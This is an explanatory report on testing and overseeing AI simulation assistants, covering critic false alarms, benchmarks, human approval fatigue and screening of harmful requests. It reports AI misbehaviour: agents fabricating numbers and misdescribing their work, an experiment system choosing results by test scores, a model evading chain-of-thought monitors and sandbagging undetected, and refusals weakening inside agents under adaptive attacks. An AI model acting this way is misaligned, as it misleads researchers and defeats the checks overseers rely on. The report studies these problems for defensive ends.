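The critic rejects 70% of the correct work, and the agent needs 4.4 attempts on average. A developer should therefore report a critic's false alarm rate as well as the system's pass rate with the critic switched on. These figures are not an estimate of how Paimon's critics behave.

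The graders of such tests need testing too. Park and colleagues had a language model grade their LAMMPS scripts against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Three human experts then ran 50 of the scripts without seeing the list or the model's grades, and their verdicts agreed with the model's on all 50. Park and colleagues also tested the annotator, the model that highlights relevant parts of the manual, on a type of simulation they hadn't used to develop it. Its guidance was correct in 187 of 190 cases.

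### False alarms and the base rate

How much a flag is worth depends on the *base rate*, the share of inputs that are defective before the critic sees them. Suppose a laboratory prepares 200 inputs and 5% of them are defective. There are then 10 defective inputs and 190 valid ones. A critic that performs as the GEOS critic did in its trial flags all 10 defective inputs and 11/12 of the valid ones:

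10 + 190 × 11/12 ≈ 184

Only 10 of these 184 flags, or 5.4%, point to a defective input. Inputs picked at random would be defective almost as often, 5% of the time.

With a false alarm rate of 10%, the critic flags 10 + 19 = 29 inputs, and about one flag in three is correct. Checking 29 inputs is a realistic task, and it would still find all 10 defects. In general, if the critic catches a share *s* of the defects, raises false alarms on a share *f* of the valid inputs, and the base rate is *b*, then the share of its flags that are correct is

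*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 200 inputs, for a critic that catches every defect.

| Base rate | Flags at the GEOS critic's rate | Of which correct | Flags at a 10% false alarm rate | Of which correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 184 | 1% | 22 | 9% |
| 5% | 184 | 5% | 29 | 34% |
| 20% | 187 | 21% | 56 | 71% |
| 50% | 192 | 52% | 110 | 91% |

A trial with matched pairs has a base rate of 50%, because half of the inputs are defective by design. A critic with a 10% false alarm rate would look excellent in such a trial, with 91% of its flags correct. In a laboratory where 5% of inputs are defective, two thirds of the same critic's flags would be wrong. The share of correct flags therefore does not carry over from a trial to ordinary use, although the detection rate and the false alarm rate may.

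Improvements elsewhere in the system also make flags less reliable. If new coded checks cut the base rate from 5% to 2.5%, the critic in the example flags about 25 inputs, of which only 5 are defective. The system is safer, but four out of five flags are now false alarms, and people may begin to dismiss them.

To estimate the base rate of defects, a laboratory needs experts to examine a random sample of its real inputs, including those the critic passed. Examining only the flagged inputs would leave out the defects the critic misses.

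### Repeating the same request

Since a language model can respond differently to the same request, one successful run is weak evidence that a system is reliable. Several successful runs are better evidence, but not by as much as people tend to expect. If the true rate of silent errors is *p*, the probability of seeing none in 30 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record is

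*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A laboratory that sees no silent errors in 30 runs can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in ten. By the same calculation, the five clean runs of the carbon dioxide request in the GEOS tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. For larger numbers of runs, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without an error.

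The same uncertainty applies when errors do occur. Paimon's 30 full runs included four silent errors, a rate of 13%. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 30%, so the data are consistent with a silent error in one run in 20 or in nearly one in three.

These calculations apply only to repeats of the requests in the test. Paimon's 30 runs covered three solvents, with 10 runs each and the same procedure throughout, so they are little evidence of how it would handle another property or material. A developer would learn more about the system's range from 30 different requests run once each, but less about whether it handles any one of them consistently.

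Repeating a run can also help when nobody knows the right answer, since two runs that disagree can't both be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the runs are right, because they can share a mistake. In the lithium-ion script test, 99 of the 100 scripts from Paimon's basic version misused the same option.

Rewording a request can expose some errors that repeating it does not. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), Argonne National Laboratory's method for evaluating research assistants, gives an example from chemistry. Chemists can write the same molecule in several notations, so the researchers asked GPT-4 about a molecule in one notation and then in another. Its answers often changed, and its accuracy generally fell with the alternative notation. The model is old, but the test suits simulation requests. "Inject 2 kg/s until day 1,460" and "inject 7.2 tonnes an hour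 until day 1,460" should produce the same injection schedule, and ordinary code can check this by comparing the two input files, without a correct answer for reference.

Differences between runs may also point to gaps in the instructions. Paimon's planner reported poor straight-line fits inconsistently, and its prompt did not say how to report a result that missed the standard. Park and colleagues note that human researchers vary in similar ways. However, developers can reduce an assistant's variation by making its instructions more specific.

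### Staged tests

Hundreds of full runs are often impractical. Park and colleagues used 300 runs for each of the four versions of Paimon they tested. At about 12 hours per run, each version would have needed up to 3,600 hours, and all four up to 14,400 hours, or about 20 months on one graphics processor.

The developers' staged test avoids most of this by giving the agent saved results at each gate. They need to run the simulations only once for each solvent, and most of the remaining computation is for the language model.

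The saved results also make strict marking possible. Every agent that reaches the last stage has the same simulation data, so the test can accept only a diffusivity that almost exactly matches the one right answer. With a fresh simulation each time, random variation in the result would hide small mistakes. Park and colleagues worded the request so that only one mixture of molecules met all its conditions. Otherwise, a correct agent could have chosen a different mixture and failed. Because each run stops at its first failure, developers can also calculate each stage's pass rate among the runs that reached it, and see where a new component helps.

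This method has costs of its own:

- The agent never has to deal with a real simulation that crashes, drifts or gives an unclear result.
- It gets no chance to notice a mistake later and go back, so the test may underestimate a system that is good at recovering.
- It has to follow the expected sequence. The test identified stages by counting submitted jobs, and a fourth job counted as a failure. An agent that extended its simulation for a good reason would have failed.

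The 30 full runs give an idea of how much the staged test leaves out. Eight contained an error. Four of those errors were of types that the gates test for, and the other four came from the poor straight-line fits, which the saved data never produced. The gates covered three of the four silent errors. Staged tests are therefore good for comparing versions of a system, but a developer still needs some full runs to find the problems that only real simulations create.

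### MDGYM

The GEOS system and Paimon were tested mainly on problems that their developers knew well. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of general coding agents on 169 problems in molecular dynamics. The problems use two common programs, LAMMPS and GROMACS, and agents have to compute 303 quantities in total. Many of the problems started as published tutorials or examples, but the researchers changed the material or conditions so that an agent could not run an existing file.

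Easy problems involve quantities such as temperature or pressure, which need little further analysis. Medium problems need more analysis, such as counting hydrogen bonds. Hard problems need a special kind of simulation or a curve fitted to the results, for example to find a material's stiffness or viscosity. An answer is correct if it is within 5% of the experts' simulation result, and a problem is solved only if every required quantity is correct. The agents receive the starting files but get no marks or hints while they work.

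Each agent had a time limit of

300 + 3*t* seconds

where *t* is the time the reference simulation takes. For a two-minute simulation, this is 11 minutes, including all planning, script writing and repairs. The tests ran from 25 April to 5 May 2026.

| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 21% | 4% | 4% |
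| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 2% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| OpenHands, gpt-oss-20B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These scores are very low, but most of the failures were missing answers rather than silent errors. On easy problems, Claude Code tried to run a simulation in 84% of cases and Codex in 98%, but they produced an answer in only 33% and 37%. Between 12% and 16% of their attempts ended with a wrong answer. On hard problems, they answered about a quarter of the time, and only about one answer in six was correct. This is closer to the behavior of an assistant that answers and is usually wrong, which is more dangerous than one that fails to finish.

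The open models failed differently. Qwen3-Coder ran a simulation on only 23% of the easy problems but answered 58%, so it must have invented many of its numbers. Fabricated answers accounted for 46% of the errors in its failed attempts. For the smaller gpt-oss model, stopping too early accounted for 82% of errors. The output checks described earlier would stop most invented answers because they require a real result file behind every number.

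The data only partly support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the failures come from a lack of physical understanding and not from poor code. Syntax errors were the most common type for both leading agents, at 37% of Claude Code's errors and 50% of Codex's. For LAMMPS, about three quarters of the errors in running the simulator concerned syntax. Others did involve physics, such as using the wrong model of the forces between atoms, or an unstable starting arrangement that made atoms fly out of the simulated box. Syntax errors are easy to detect, and the earlier sections showed that documentation and a trial run can remove nearly all of them. With more time and better access to manuals, the same models might have scored much higher. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the time limit may put agents that plan for longer at a disadvantage.

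The benchmark appears sound, though not perfect. Five experts repeated 50 of the simulations, and 87 of their 95 values (92%) fell within 5% of the reference. Even a careful specialist may therefore not get a perfect score, but this matters little when the best agents solve a fifth of the easy problems. The reference values come from simulations, so a high score would show agreement with an expert's simulation, not with a laboratory measurement.

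Paimon scored 90% on its staged test, where it faced one familiar workflow and had a written expert procedure, critics and a memory of successful runs. The agents in MDGYM had none of these aids and faced 169 different problems under a tight deadline. A developed assistant given an unfamiliar request would probably perform somewhere between Paimon's result and the MDGYM scores, but neither test shows where. Newer models than those tested in MDGYM were available by October 2026 and may do considerably better.

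Other benchmarks from 2026 cover single parts of the work. Cao and colleagues' test of solver settings measures how efficiently a model reaches a required accuracy, and *SCICONVBENCH* tests whether it notices gaps in a request. Kumar and colleagues also describe MD-EvalBench, which tests whether a model can write LAMMPS code but not whether it can do everything from setting up a system to analysing the results. A model that scores well on separate parts may still do badly on a complete run, because errors accumulate over the steps.

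### Trials with researchers

Benchmarks with fixed questions don't reflect how a researcher changes the question after seeing a result, so Cappello and colleagues combine four kinds of evaluation. Multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge with little effort, and open questions test reasoning and code. *Laboratory-style* trials follow an expert closely through a research problem, and *field-style* trials collect many conversations from ordinary work.

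In a laboratory-style trial, an expert works through a real problem with several models, from the literature search to the analysis, giving each model the same prompts. The expert comments on every response and compares it with what a human research assistant would have done. Some of the problems should be unsolved, and others should have been solved too recently for the models to have learned the solution in training. The first three trials, in computer science, took about 20 hours of conversation and produced about 250 pages of material.

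This is too expensive to repeat often, but it shows where a model goes wrong and gives a simple measure of progress. In one trial, the models had to find the central idea of a recent paper on saving the state of a long computation. GPT-4o needed five prompts, and the later o1-preview, with added instructions for scientific work, needed one. For a simulation assistant, the measure could be the number of corrections an expert makes before the input file is right.

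A field-style trial covers more cases in less detail. At a session in November 2024, Argonne researchers brought their own problems and held 180 conversations with o1-preview. Afterwards, 59% said that it noticeably improved their productivity, and 21% found its solutions notably novel. A second language model then scored 125 of the conversations on 29 skills. Cappello and colleagues treat these scores only as a proof of concept, because language models tend to judge more generously than people do.

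Field-style trials can also use behaviour as evidence, since a user who rephrases a question or abandons a conversation has probably received a poor answer. This reveals misunderstandings and crashes but misses silent errors, which leave the user satisfied. High ratings are therefore weak evidence of correctness, and a laboratory that runs a field trial should also have experts recalculate a random sample of the accepted results. The same sample would provide the base rate of errors needed to judge the critic's flags.

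When several experts reviewed the same multiple-choice questions for Argonne's benchmark, they agreed on whether to accept a question only 61% of the time. A trial that depends on expert judgement should therefore have at least two people mark some of the same cases, to find out how much of the error rate comes from the marking.

### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular combination of language model, instructions, checks, simulator and type of problem. Changing any of these can change the error rate.

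| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New language model, or new reasoning setting | Different mistakes, and a critic with different false alarms | Matched pairs and staged tests, then some full runs |
| New simulator version | Outdated documentation, changed defaults, saved results that no longer apply | Reference simulations first, then a new set of staged tests |
| New type of physics or material | No construction rules or checks for the new case | Everything, with new test cases |
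| New prompts, rules or memory | Repairs for one case that break another | All earlier cases, plus some unseen ones |

Simulator upgrades are easy to overlook because the language model has not changed. The GEOS system gives its model a stored copy of the documentation, which stays the same until someone replaces it. Paimon fixes the versions of its scientific software in one package, so upgrades happen only when someone decides to make them. A language model hosted on a company's servers is harder to control because the company may change or withdraw it.

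A new domain needs the most work. Taverniers and colleagues say their results do not establish that the system can handle unfamiliar configurations, and that new physics requires new rules and checks. They plan a test on problems, prompts and defects that nobody sees until the rules, checks and repair limits are final. Hidden test cases lose their value once developers use the results to change the system. For example, if the developers of the rejected critic rewrite its prompt to reduce false alarms, they can no longer use the original 12 pairs to test whether the new version works.

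Between large tests, a laboratory can rerun a small fixed set of tests to notice unannounced changes. Suppose a system normally succeeds in 95% of runs, and the laboratory repeats 30 runs every month and investigates if four or more fail. If nothing has changed, this raises a false alarm in about 6% of months. If the success rate has fallen to 85%, the monthly test has about a 68% chance of detecting it, so it could easily miss the decline in the first month but would probably detect it by the second.

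## Deciding what a person must review

A laboratory can use measured error rates to judge how far to trust its assistant, but its experts do not have time to check everything the assistant does. A sensible rule is to give people the decisions that depend on the purpose of the work or on knowledge of the real system. Ordinary code can handle anything that a calculation can settle, such as whether the units agree.

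### Decisions that belong to people

| Decision | Why a person should make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The aim | Only the researcher knows what the answer is for | A closed block of rock cannot show whether carbon dioxide leaks |
| Modelling assumptions | Several choices may be physically valid | Whether the fluids in a reservoir compress |
| Costly or irreversible steps | Someone has to answer for the loss | Starting a month-long run, or deleting the saved states needed to restart it |
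| Conflicts that no rule resolves | Nobody has decided which requirement should give way | A request that needs two GEOS features that do not work together |
| The final scientific claim | The simulator computes only what its model implies | Whether the result applies to a real storage site |

Different people can make these decisions. The geologist knows the aim, but a GEOS specialist may be better able to judge an assumption about the fluids, and whoever pays for the computing should approve a month-long run.

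For a costly step, a rough calculation shows whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose the step goes wrong with probability *p*, the reviewer catches the mistake with probability *c*, and the mistake would cost *L*. A review that costs *r* pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose ten minutes of an expert's time costs $10, an hour on a graphics processor costs $2, and the reviewer catches every mistake. A 12-hour run then costs $24, so reviewing inputs saves money only if more than about 42% of them are wrong. For a campaign of 2,000 processor hours, the threshold falls to 0.25%. But *L* should also include the harm from a wrong result that nobody notices, which may be much larger than the computing bill.

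Software developers already make similar distinctions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much less willing to allow destructive actions, access to sensitive data, or anything outside the task they had set. The researchers recommend that agents make it clearer whether a user can reverse an action, and that users be able to reject a single action without rejecting the whole approach. A geologist using a simulation assistant could then reject one mesh without abandoning the plan to simulate the site.

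### Every stage, fixed gates or exceptions

The most cautious schedule requires a person's approval at every stage. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes two assistants for computer science research, Carl and Zochi, that work this way. Experts must verify the output before experiments begin, before the system presents its results, and after the presentation is finished. Reviewers then have a chance to stop a mistake before later stages build on it, but each stage that developers add gives them more work.

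The genetics system of Balis and colleagues has two fixed gates. At the first, the scientist sees the plan in readable form and can approve, revise or reject it. The system then downloads the data and measures their size. At the second gate, the scientist sees the number of tasks, the estimated peak storage and the projected running time, and decides whether to start. This second summary covers the computing resources the workflow needs but little of its scientific content, so a scientist who misses a wrong gene at the first gate will probably miss it at the second too.

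Agent-MD, the system that Wang and colleagues used to simulate drying clay, asks for help only in exceptional cases once a researcher has approved the campaign. Its code can pause for five kinds of event:

- a simulation that does not settle in the expected way
- a conflict over which saved state a simulation came from
- a failure of unknown type
- a case that needs interpretation
- a finished batch for which someone had requested a review

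The code then collects the relevant evidence, such as the reason for stopping, the previous decision and the history of the saved files. A person and a language model can read the same files.

At ten minutes each, a researcher would have needed 20 hours to review all 120 of the campaign's segments, or two and a half hours to review only the 15 accepted simulations. The code paused just one simulation, so reviewing only paused simulations would have taken ten minutes, plus the time to fix the problem.

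Reviewing only exceptions saves time but relies on the rules to detect errors, and a silent error usually raises no exception. Wang and colleagues describe their acceptance criteria as practical indicators, not proof that the clay had reached equilibrium. A laboratory that reviews only exceptions should also check a random sample of accepted results. If a fault affects 10% of them, a sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one affected result, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. At ten minutes per result, this takes less than four hours.

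### How false alarms become workload

In the earlier example, 10 of 200 inputs were defective, and a critic with the GEOS critic's false alarm rate raised 184 flags. At ten minutes each, these take about 31 hours to review. Checking all 200 inputs without a critic would take 33 hours, so the critic saves almost no time. A false alarm rate of 10% would reduce the flags to 29 and the review time to about 5 hours. The time spent per real defect would fall from about three hours to half an hour.

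The first workload also discourages careful work. A reviewer who approved all 184 flagged inputs without reading them would be right 174 times, or 95% of the time. Someone who read them would have about a 31% chance of finding no defect in the first 20. Reviewers notice the wasted time immediately but may never learn about a silent error that got through, so they can easily conclude that reading the inputs is pointless.

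In research on automation, *disuse* means ignoring an aid that could help, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work that often traces it to false alarms. The opposite mistake is *automation bias*, or relying on an aid too much, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem that the aid did not flag. A poor critic could cause both mistakes at once if reviewers dismiss its flags but assume that anything it passes is correct.

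### How people respond to approval requests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

The most direct evidence on approvals comes from programming agents. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers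 had little to lose in an artificial environment, so people working on their own projects might be more careful. The decline still fits what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily help them supervise an agent. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or blocked each action individually. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the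 share of excessive actions that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules.

The participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had explicitly approved 133. Yan's counts imply that participants with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who reviewed each action blocked about 60%.

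Both figures are far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants saw a bad action in more than a third of cases, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session. The gap is consistent with the effect of false alarms, since people have more reason to check when they often find a problem. But the studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap.

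Many approval requests also contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents that work on a user's files, and links 31 of them to uninformative requests. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a geologist asked to approve running GEOS on a particular input file can't tell from the request what the simulation will do.

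### What a reviewer needs to see

A better request puts what the user asked for beside what the file contains. For the carbon dioxide simulation, part of it might look like this:

| Quantity | User's request | Input file | Source of the value | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection rate | 2 kg/s | 2 kg/s | Request | Matches |
| End of injection | Day 1,460 | 126,144,000 s | Request, converted by code | Matches |
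| Porosity | Not stated | 0.2 | Language model | Physically possible |
| Outer boundaries | Not stated | No entry, so closed | Simulator default | None |

Code has already dealt with the first two rows, so the geologist can spend the ten minutes on the other two. An assistant can build the fourth column only if it keeps a provenance record for each value. Each result also needs a link to the script and data that produced it, because a reviewer who receives only a plot cannot inspect the simulation scripts, where Park and colleagues found the silent errors.

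*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a machine's advice if they have to decide before seeing it. A geologist, for example, could write down the expected mass of stored gas before opening the result. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A table of values beside the request is easier to check than a fluent paragraph about why the setup is sound, which may only persuade the reviewer.

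Reviewers should also see the failed attempts, because a good result means less if an agent picked it from many. Luo and colleagues showed that The AI Scientist v2, which runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, uses test scores to choose among experiments. They took sets of five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. Before the reversal, the system never selected the experiment with the worst training and validation scores. Afterwards, it selected that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, because the experiment now had the best test score. A reader who sees only the selected experiment cannot tell that its test score influenced the choice.

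Luo and colleagues then measured how much the hidden records help detect flaws. They collected 200 research projects for each of four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and picking results after seeing the test scores. Half of each set contained the flaw. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check for the flaw, first with only the finished paper and then with the logs and code as well.

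| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flaws detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. Adding logs and code helped most with detecting leakage, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows which data went into training. The researchers inserted some of the flaws, so naturally occurring ones may be harder to find. The auditor was also a language model, and a person with limited time might gain less from the logs and code.

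Even with access to every file, the auditor raised too many false alarms to work alone. If 10 of 200 projects were flawed, it would flag about eight of them, along with about 57 sound ones.

### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. This text may not accurately record why an agent chose each value, because a model's account of its work can differ from what it did. For example, JutulGPT described compressible fluids as having constant densities.

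Developers also read a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths.

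These results come largely from tests that told the model to hide something, which people don't do when preparing a simulation. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and it reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The findings are therefore not evidence that Astra conceals mistakes in scientific work, but they make it less safe to assume that nothing went wrong because the reasoning mentions no problem. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

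The record could also disappear if the model is changed. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their work without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all.

A laboratory can still store an agent's chain of thought, because it may show a reviewer where the agent was uncertain or considered another value. But the evidence for a number should be the input file, the command that ran and the saved output, because their meaning doesn't depend on which model was used.

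### What experts saw in two rejected papers

Good files do not guarantee good conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data assumes. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors.

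The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the paper on data tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five main personality traits by hand, and that one of its measures might be circular. Ordinary code that confirmed every number in these papers came from a real run would not detect that the first paper's experiments were too narrow to support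 its conclusion.

Language-model critics raised many of the same objections in the agents' final self-reviews, including that six failed statistics do not show that nothing would work. But they listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the self-reviews never recommended acceptance, yet neither agent started again with a new approach. The experts contributed mainly by recognising which objections were fatal. The test included no good paper, so it is unclear how well the critics could tell good work from bad.

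Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given the data-table question, but more capable models have appeared since. A simulation assistant has an easier task because its user supplies the question. It could still draw the same kind of unsupported conclusion, for example by trying three injection schedules and concluding that a site cannot store gas.

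### When review becomes the bottleneck

Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because experts took days to grade each one. This supports the argument against human review, which is that it will hold research back as assistants get faster, and that people are too unreliable as reviewers to justify the delay.

The best evidence for it is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%), and its performance did not decline in long sessions. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A separate analysis looked at real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared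 with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap.

Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default, so independent researchers should repeat the test. The company reports how many dangerous commands the classifier missed in the experiment, but not how many safe ones it blocked. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to working systems.

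The result probably applies well to steps such as deleting files, where the danger is visible in the command and a general rule covers it. It applies much less to modelling assumptions, because a classifier cannot determine from an input file whether, for example, closed boundaries suit a particular site. That depends on the local geology and on what the geologist wants to know.

People also seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A rejected plan did not necessarily contain a mistake, but the difference suggests users were reading the plans. A laboratory could therefore let software handle most individual actions and ask its experts to review the plan, the assumptions and the final claim.

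This also keeps the workload manageable, because one plan can cover many runs. If a researcher had spent an hour reviewing the plan for the clay campaign, the review would have averaged 30 seconds per segment. But a mistake in a shared rule, or in the code that applies it, can affect every run. Agent-MD's counting mistake was in the code, so a review of the plan would have missed it. It was found only because it stopped a healthy simulation. A similar mistake that accepted simulations too early would not have stopped any, so someone would have had to examine a sample of the accepted results to find it.

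## Preventing dangerous requests and unsafe actions

A simulation can match the user's request, pass every physics check and still help someone do harm. A program that predicts toxicity gives the same numbers to a chemist looking for a safer drug and to someone looking for a poison. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-design model and it generated lethal compounds.

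An assistant can cause harm even without a malicious user, because it can take actions nobody asked for or follow instructions it finds in outside text.

| Hazard | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A user wants help making a dangerous substance | Screening of requests, steps and outputs |
| Action beyond the task | The assistant deletes another group's results to free disk space | Limited permissions and isolation |
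| Outside influence | A downloaded file tells the assistant to send private data elsewhere | Separating data from commands, and limited permissions |

### Screening requests

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, a 2023 preprint, describes how the developers of Coscientist, a chemistry assistant, tested it with 11 requests to make controlled drugs or chemical weapons. They did not carry out any of the syntheses. For four of the substances, the assistant wrote a plan and tried to look up how to carry it out. It refused two requests immediately because it recognised the names, and the other five only after searching the web. The developers warned that a user could get around the search by rewording the request or falsely claiming to have permission, and that the system was less likely to recognise a harmful substance that was not already known.

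Bran and colleagues built safety checks into ChemCrow. When a user asks how to make a molecule, ordinary code searches for it in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and an export-control list, and stops the work if it finds a match. Another check looks for explosives. A persuasive prompt cannot change the result of the list search, but the lists contain only substances that somebody has already classified. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports that ChemCrow still gave relevant information when asked for alternatives to a controlled medicine.

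Later systems also use a language model to assess a request's purpose. This covers more cases but brings back false alarms, which are a worse problem here because misuse is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a screen catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 1,009 requests, and fewer than 1% of those flags are correct. Toxicologists and virologists would probably trigger many of the false alarms, because their ordinary work involves dangerous substances. A laboratory can reduce false alarms by checking who its users are and approving certain kinds of work in advance.

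Screening also has to cover scientific fraud. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) uses SciIntBench, a set of 1,350 research prompts that mixes legitimate requests with requests for misconduct, some more explicit than others. Checking results one at a time offers little protection against some kinds of fraud, such as having an assistant run 20 correct simulations and report only the one that supports a claim.

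### Refusals can weaken inside an agent

A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may not refuse them when it is part of a scientific assistant. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first with each model alone and then with it inside each of five science agents. They sent each request as written and also used an adaptive attack, which rewords a request based on the model's earlier answers.

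| Model | Direct requests: change in harmful answers inside the agents | Adaptive attack: model alone | Adaptive attack: inside the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 to +70 points | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 to +46 points | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −2 to +18 points | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −2 to 0 points | 2% | 8–30% |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of direct requests when used alone and 72% when used inside an agent called DrugAgent. Putting the newest model inside an agent hardly changed its rate of harmful answers to direct requests, but the adaptive attack still worked much better there than on the model alone. The exact rates are uncertain because Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones were correct.

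*BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in biology. Two research agents gave step-by-step help in all ten categories of dual-use request, while three chat models mostly refused. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the agent software, because the agents used different models from the three chat models and had helped to draft the test prompts. In a separate test with the same model throughout, adding the agent software raised the score on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry from 74.6% to 78.5%, so an agent can make a model more capable as well as less likely to refuse.

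Developers should test the safety of the finished assistant and compare it with that of the model alone. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating these tests whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration change. They did not establish which part of an agent weakens refusals. Provatas and colleagues suspect that an agent can split a harmful goal into subtasks that the model does not refuse.

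### Reviewing a project as a whole

A project may be harmful even if each step looks harmless. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a research system that checks for danger at four points: the request, the discussion between agents, the use of tools and the finished paper. The system can respond to a request with a warning instead of rejecting it, because risky research may still be worth doing.

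Zhu and colleagues also made SciSafetyBench, a benchmark with 240 risky research tasks and 120 scenarios for using laboratory tools. Some of the tasks are openly malicious, and others hide a harmful purpose. The rest have no malicious purpose but could cause harm by accident or involve dangerous procedures. They report that their checks improved safety by about 35% over earlier AI research systems.

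These checks work separately, so a warning about the request does not reach the tool monitor. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added a shared record of risk with five levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level is the highest that any check has assigned so far, and certain combinations of risks raise it by one more level. For example, if the request receives a "warning", a later step that looks safe does not lower the overall level.

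Before each tool call, a language model also reviews it together with all earlier calls. The model can allow, change or block the call, and it suggests a safer alternative when it intervenes. In one biology task, an agent made a series of requests for information about a pathogen, each of which looked acceptable by itself. The reviewer blocked the third request and directed the agent to a harmless organism.

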